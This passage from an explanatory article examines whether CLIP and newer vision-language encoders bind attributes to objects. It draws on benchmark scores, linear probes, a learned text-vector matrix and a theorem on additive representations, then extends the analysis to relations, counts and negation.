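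$$b_{\text{red cube}} + b_{\text{blue sphere}} - b_{\text{blue cube}} - b_{\text{red sphere}}$$

The better the word sums fit, the smaller this difference becomes.

### Does CLIP confuse the captions?

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ARO, a benchmark built from annotated photographs. In the attribute test, the model chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation test swaps subject and object, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the word-order test, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions.

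Some of the wrong captions are implausible for any picture, so a model could reject them from the text alone. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using computer-generated cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The model picks the correct label from five. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere where the answer is "red cube", two of the wrong labels are "red sphere" and "yellow cube".

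Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP matches pictures of two objects to the correct caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. They used simple shapes from the CLEVR dataset and animals from the PUG:SPARE dataset. They also report the word-order scores in the table.

| Test | Study | Chance | CLIP |
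|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in photographs | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 50% | 62% |
| Spatial relations in photographs | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 50% | 56% |
| Verbs in photographs | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 50% | 61% |
| Word order, COCO captions | Koishigarina and colleagues | 20% | 48% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | Koishigarina and colleagues | 20% | 60% |
| One coloured shape | Lewis and colleagues | 20% | 92% |
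| Two coloured shapes | Lewis and colleagues | 20% | 31% |
| Swapped colours, shapes | Koishigarina and colleagues | 50% | 56% |
| Swapped attributes, animals | Koishigarina and colleagues | 50% | 50% |

CLIP recognises a single coloured shape almost every time, so its trouble with two shapes doesn't come from failing to recognise colours or shapes. Its score of 31% is above the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels, and close to the 33% expected from a model that recognised every colour and shape but ignored which went together. Such a model would rule out the two labels that name something absent and guess among the other three. CLIP's mistakes also fit this account, since only 1.5% of them had both the colour and the shape wrong.

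The word-order scores are well above chance, so CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. But for about half of the COCO images, it scores a scrambled caption higher than the original.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. When they shuffled the words in all the captions of two standard image-search collections, most models were only slightly worse at matching captions to images. CLIP trains on much the same task. A batch rarely contains both "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", so recognising the objects and colours is usually enough to find the right caption.

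Other vision-language models of the time did better on some tasks. BLIP scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, so a model can be good at matching attributes to objects and still handle relations poorly.

### What each encoder knows

When CLIP chooses the wrong caption, its vectors may lack information about which colour belongs to which object, or comparing the vectors may fail to use that information. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues tested the image and text encoders separately. For each object, such as the cube, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the vector of a two-object picture or caption.

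| Probe accuracy | Chance | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes (CLEVR) | 12% | 96% | 100% |
| Animals (PUG:SPARE) | 12% | 95% | 100% |

Chance is too low a baseline, though, because picking at random between the two colours present would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders only to identify which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's vectors clearly contain more binding information than these encoders' vectors, but the gap for captions is much smaller than the one between 12% and 100%.

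They also trained a classifier to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while accuracy at matching the pictures to captions stayed at chance. But the accuracy of the probes for individual colours fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

Koishigarina and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that both encoders record binding. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a matrix $A$, which they applied to the text vectors before comparing them with images. The training used swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose to 95% for shapes and 94% for animals. If text vectors were exact sums of word vectors, a caption and its swapped version would have the same vector, and no matrix could separate them.

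A small example shows how this can happen without affecting CLIP's choices:

| | Shared content | Binding in text | Binding in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red cube and blue sphere" | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "blue cube and red sphere" | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Picture of a blue cube and a red sphere | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Each picture has a dot product of 1 with both captions, so CLIP picks the right caption only at chance. A matrix that moves the text's binding entry into the last column raises the dot product with the right caption to 1.04 and lowers the other to 0.96. Koishigarina and colleagues found something similar in CLIP, where the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.20 and the matrix raised it to between 0.65 and 0.78.

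The gains were smaller on photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 63% to 82% on its relation test. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. When Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their two-object pictures, accuracy reached 87% on the combinations of colour and shape used in training but only 0.25% on new ones. Near-perfect results on artificial pictures therefore don't show that CLIP's binding information is easy to use in general.

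### A good description of a defect

The example above also shows why positive sums of words can describe CLIP well. The shared content makes up 96% of each vector's squared length, and a sum of words can represent all of it. This sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the full vector and predicts every choice CLIP makes between captions, because the part it leaves out doesn't affect those choices.

A list such as "red, cube, blue, sphere" can therefore be a faithful explanation of how CLIP matches images with captions. The list omits which colour belongs to which shape, but that hardly affects the match. The omission reflects a defect in CLIP, and a decomposition that included these pairings would make CLIP's matching look better than it is.

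The same list is incomplete for someone who wants to know what the image vector contains. It leaves out binding information that a classifier trained on the vectors can use, as can Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix. The list can miss this information even when its reconstruction score is high, because the missing 4% could contain all of it. If later models bind attributes better when they compare images with text, lists of single words will explain those models less faithfully.

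Tests on single concepts can easily miss whether embeddings capture binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) describes concept vectors made by averaging CLIP's image vectors. A linear model used a picture's scores for "red" and "sphere" to predict whether the picture contained a red sphere, with a mean average precision of up to 0.971. But a picture with a red sphere always contains something red and a sphere, so the model could do this well without much information about binding.

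### Does generalising require sums?

Additivity also helps a model generalise. If the model represents "red" in the same way for every object, it can recognise a red object even if it has never seen that kind of object in red. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines whether a model could generalise like this without additive vectors.

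They describe each image by one value per concept, such as red for colour and cube for shape, and train a linear classifier for each concept on only some of the combinations. They then require that

- the classifiers leave room for every possible combination
- they are right about all combinations, including those left out of training
- they give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

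Uselis and colleagues prove that, for concepts with two values and standard training, each image vector must be a sum of one vector per concept. The change in the image vector from red to blue, for example, must also be at right angles to the change from cube to sphere. The proof covers training sets with just over half of all combinations of concept values, and small sets with one starting combination plus one variation for each concept.

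Suppose the shape classifier is trained on a red cube at (0, 0), a blue cube at (2, 0) and a blue sphere at (2, 1). Standard training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line where the second entry is 0.5. If the vectors add up, the red sphere is at (0, 1), and the classifier gets it right. If the blue sphere is instead at (3, 1) and the red sphere at (1, 1), the vectors still add up, but the changes in colour and shape are no longer at right angles. The widest-margin boundary is then the line where the two entries sum to 3. The red sphere's entries sum to only 2, so it is classified as a cube.

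Uselis and colleagues call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation. Their theorem also assumes that the classifiers are retrained on top of a fixed encoder, whereas CLIP trains its encoders once, on a single dataset. Real models can generalise fairly well without meeting these conditions exactly.

Researchers tested how close embeddings come to sums of concept vectors in several versions of CLIP, newer vision-language encoders such as SigLIP and MetaCLIP 2, and DINO, which learns from images without text. Sums of concept vectors explained 40 to 60% of the variation relevant to the concepts, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Changes in different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on new combinations of concepts. This fits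 the theory, but the correlation doesn't show that additivity caused the better results.

The newer encoders had about the same degree of additivity as CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues' concept sums also work with SigLIP, where accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell only from 0.880 to 0.878. These tests involve identifying the class or attributes of an image as a whole, so they don't show whether the newer encoders can match attributes to the right objects when an image contains several.

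Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that one value per concept can't represent which attributes belong to which objects. But their theorem doesn't rule out binding, because we could treat "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere" as separate concepts, as Koishigarina and colleagues' probes do. The vector for a picture would then be a sum such as $u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}$, where each term is a learned direction for the whole combination rather than the sum of two word vectors.

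Binding is thus compatible with the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis, but not with a dictionary of separate attributes and objects. The dictionary would need an atom for each attribute-object pair. For MIT States, it would grow from 360 atoms to 28,175, and the atom for one red object would no longer carry any information about other red objects.

### Relations, counts and negation

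Relations have the same problem. The list "dog, chase, cat" fits both a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. A larger weight on "dog" doesn't show that the dog is doing the chasing, since the dog might take up more of the picture. To express the relation, the list would need atoms for roles, such as "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased".

Weights can't serve as counts either. If a picture contains only dogs, doubling the weight of "dog" doubles the length of the sum, and CLIP removes that difference when it scales the vector to length 1. If the picture also contains a cat, 2 "dog" plus 1 "cat" points in a different direction from 1 "dog" plus 1 "cat", but the larger weight on "dog" could mean either two dogs or one large dog. Adding the word "two" doesn't show whether there are two dogs or two cats.

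A list with only positive weights can't subtract a concept to show that it is absent, and CLIP's text encoder, as we saw, handles "not" poorly. Even with a good vector for "without", the list "man, woman, hat, without" wouldn't show which person has no hat. Allowing negative weights doesn't solve this, because subtracting "hat" reduces the hat component for the whole image, even though one of the two people is wearing a hat.
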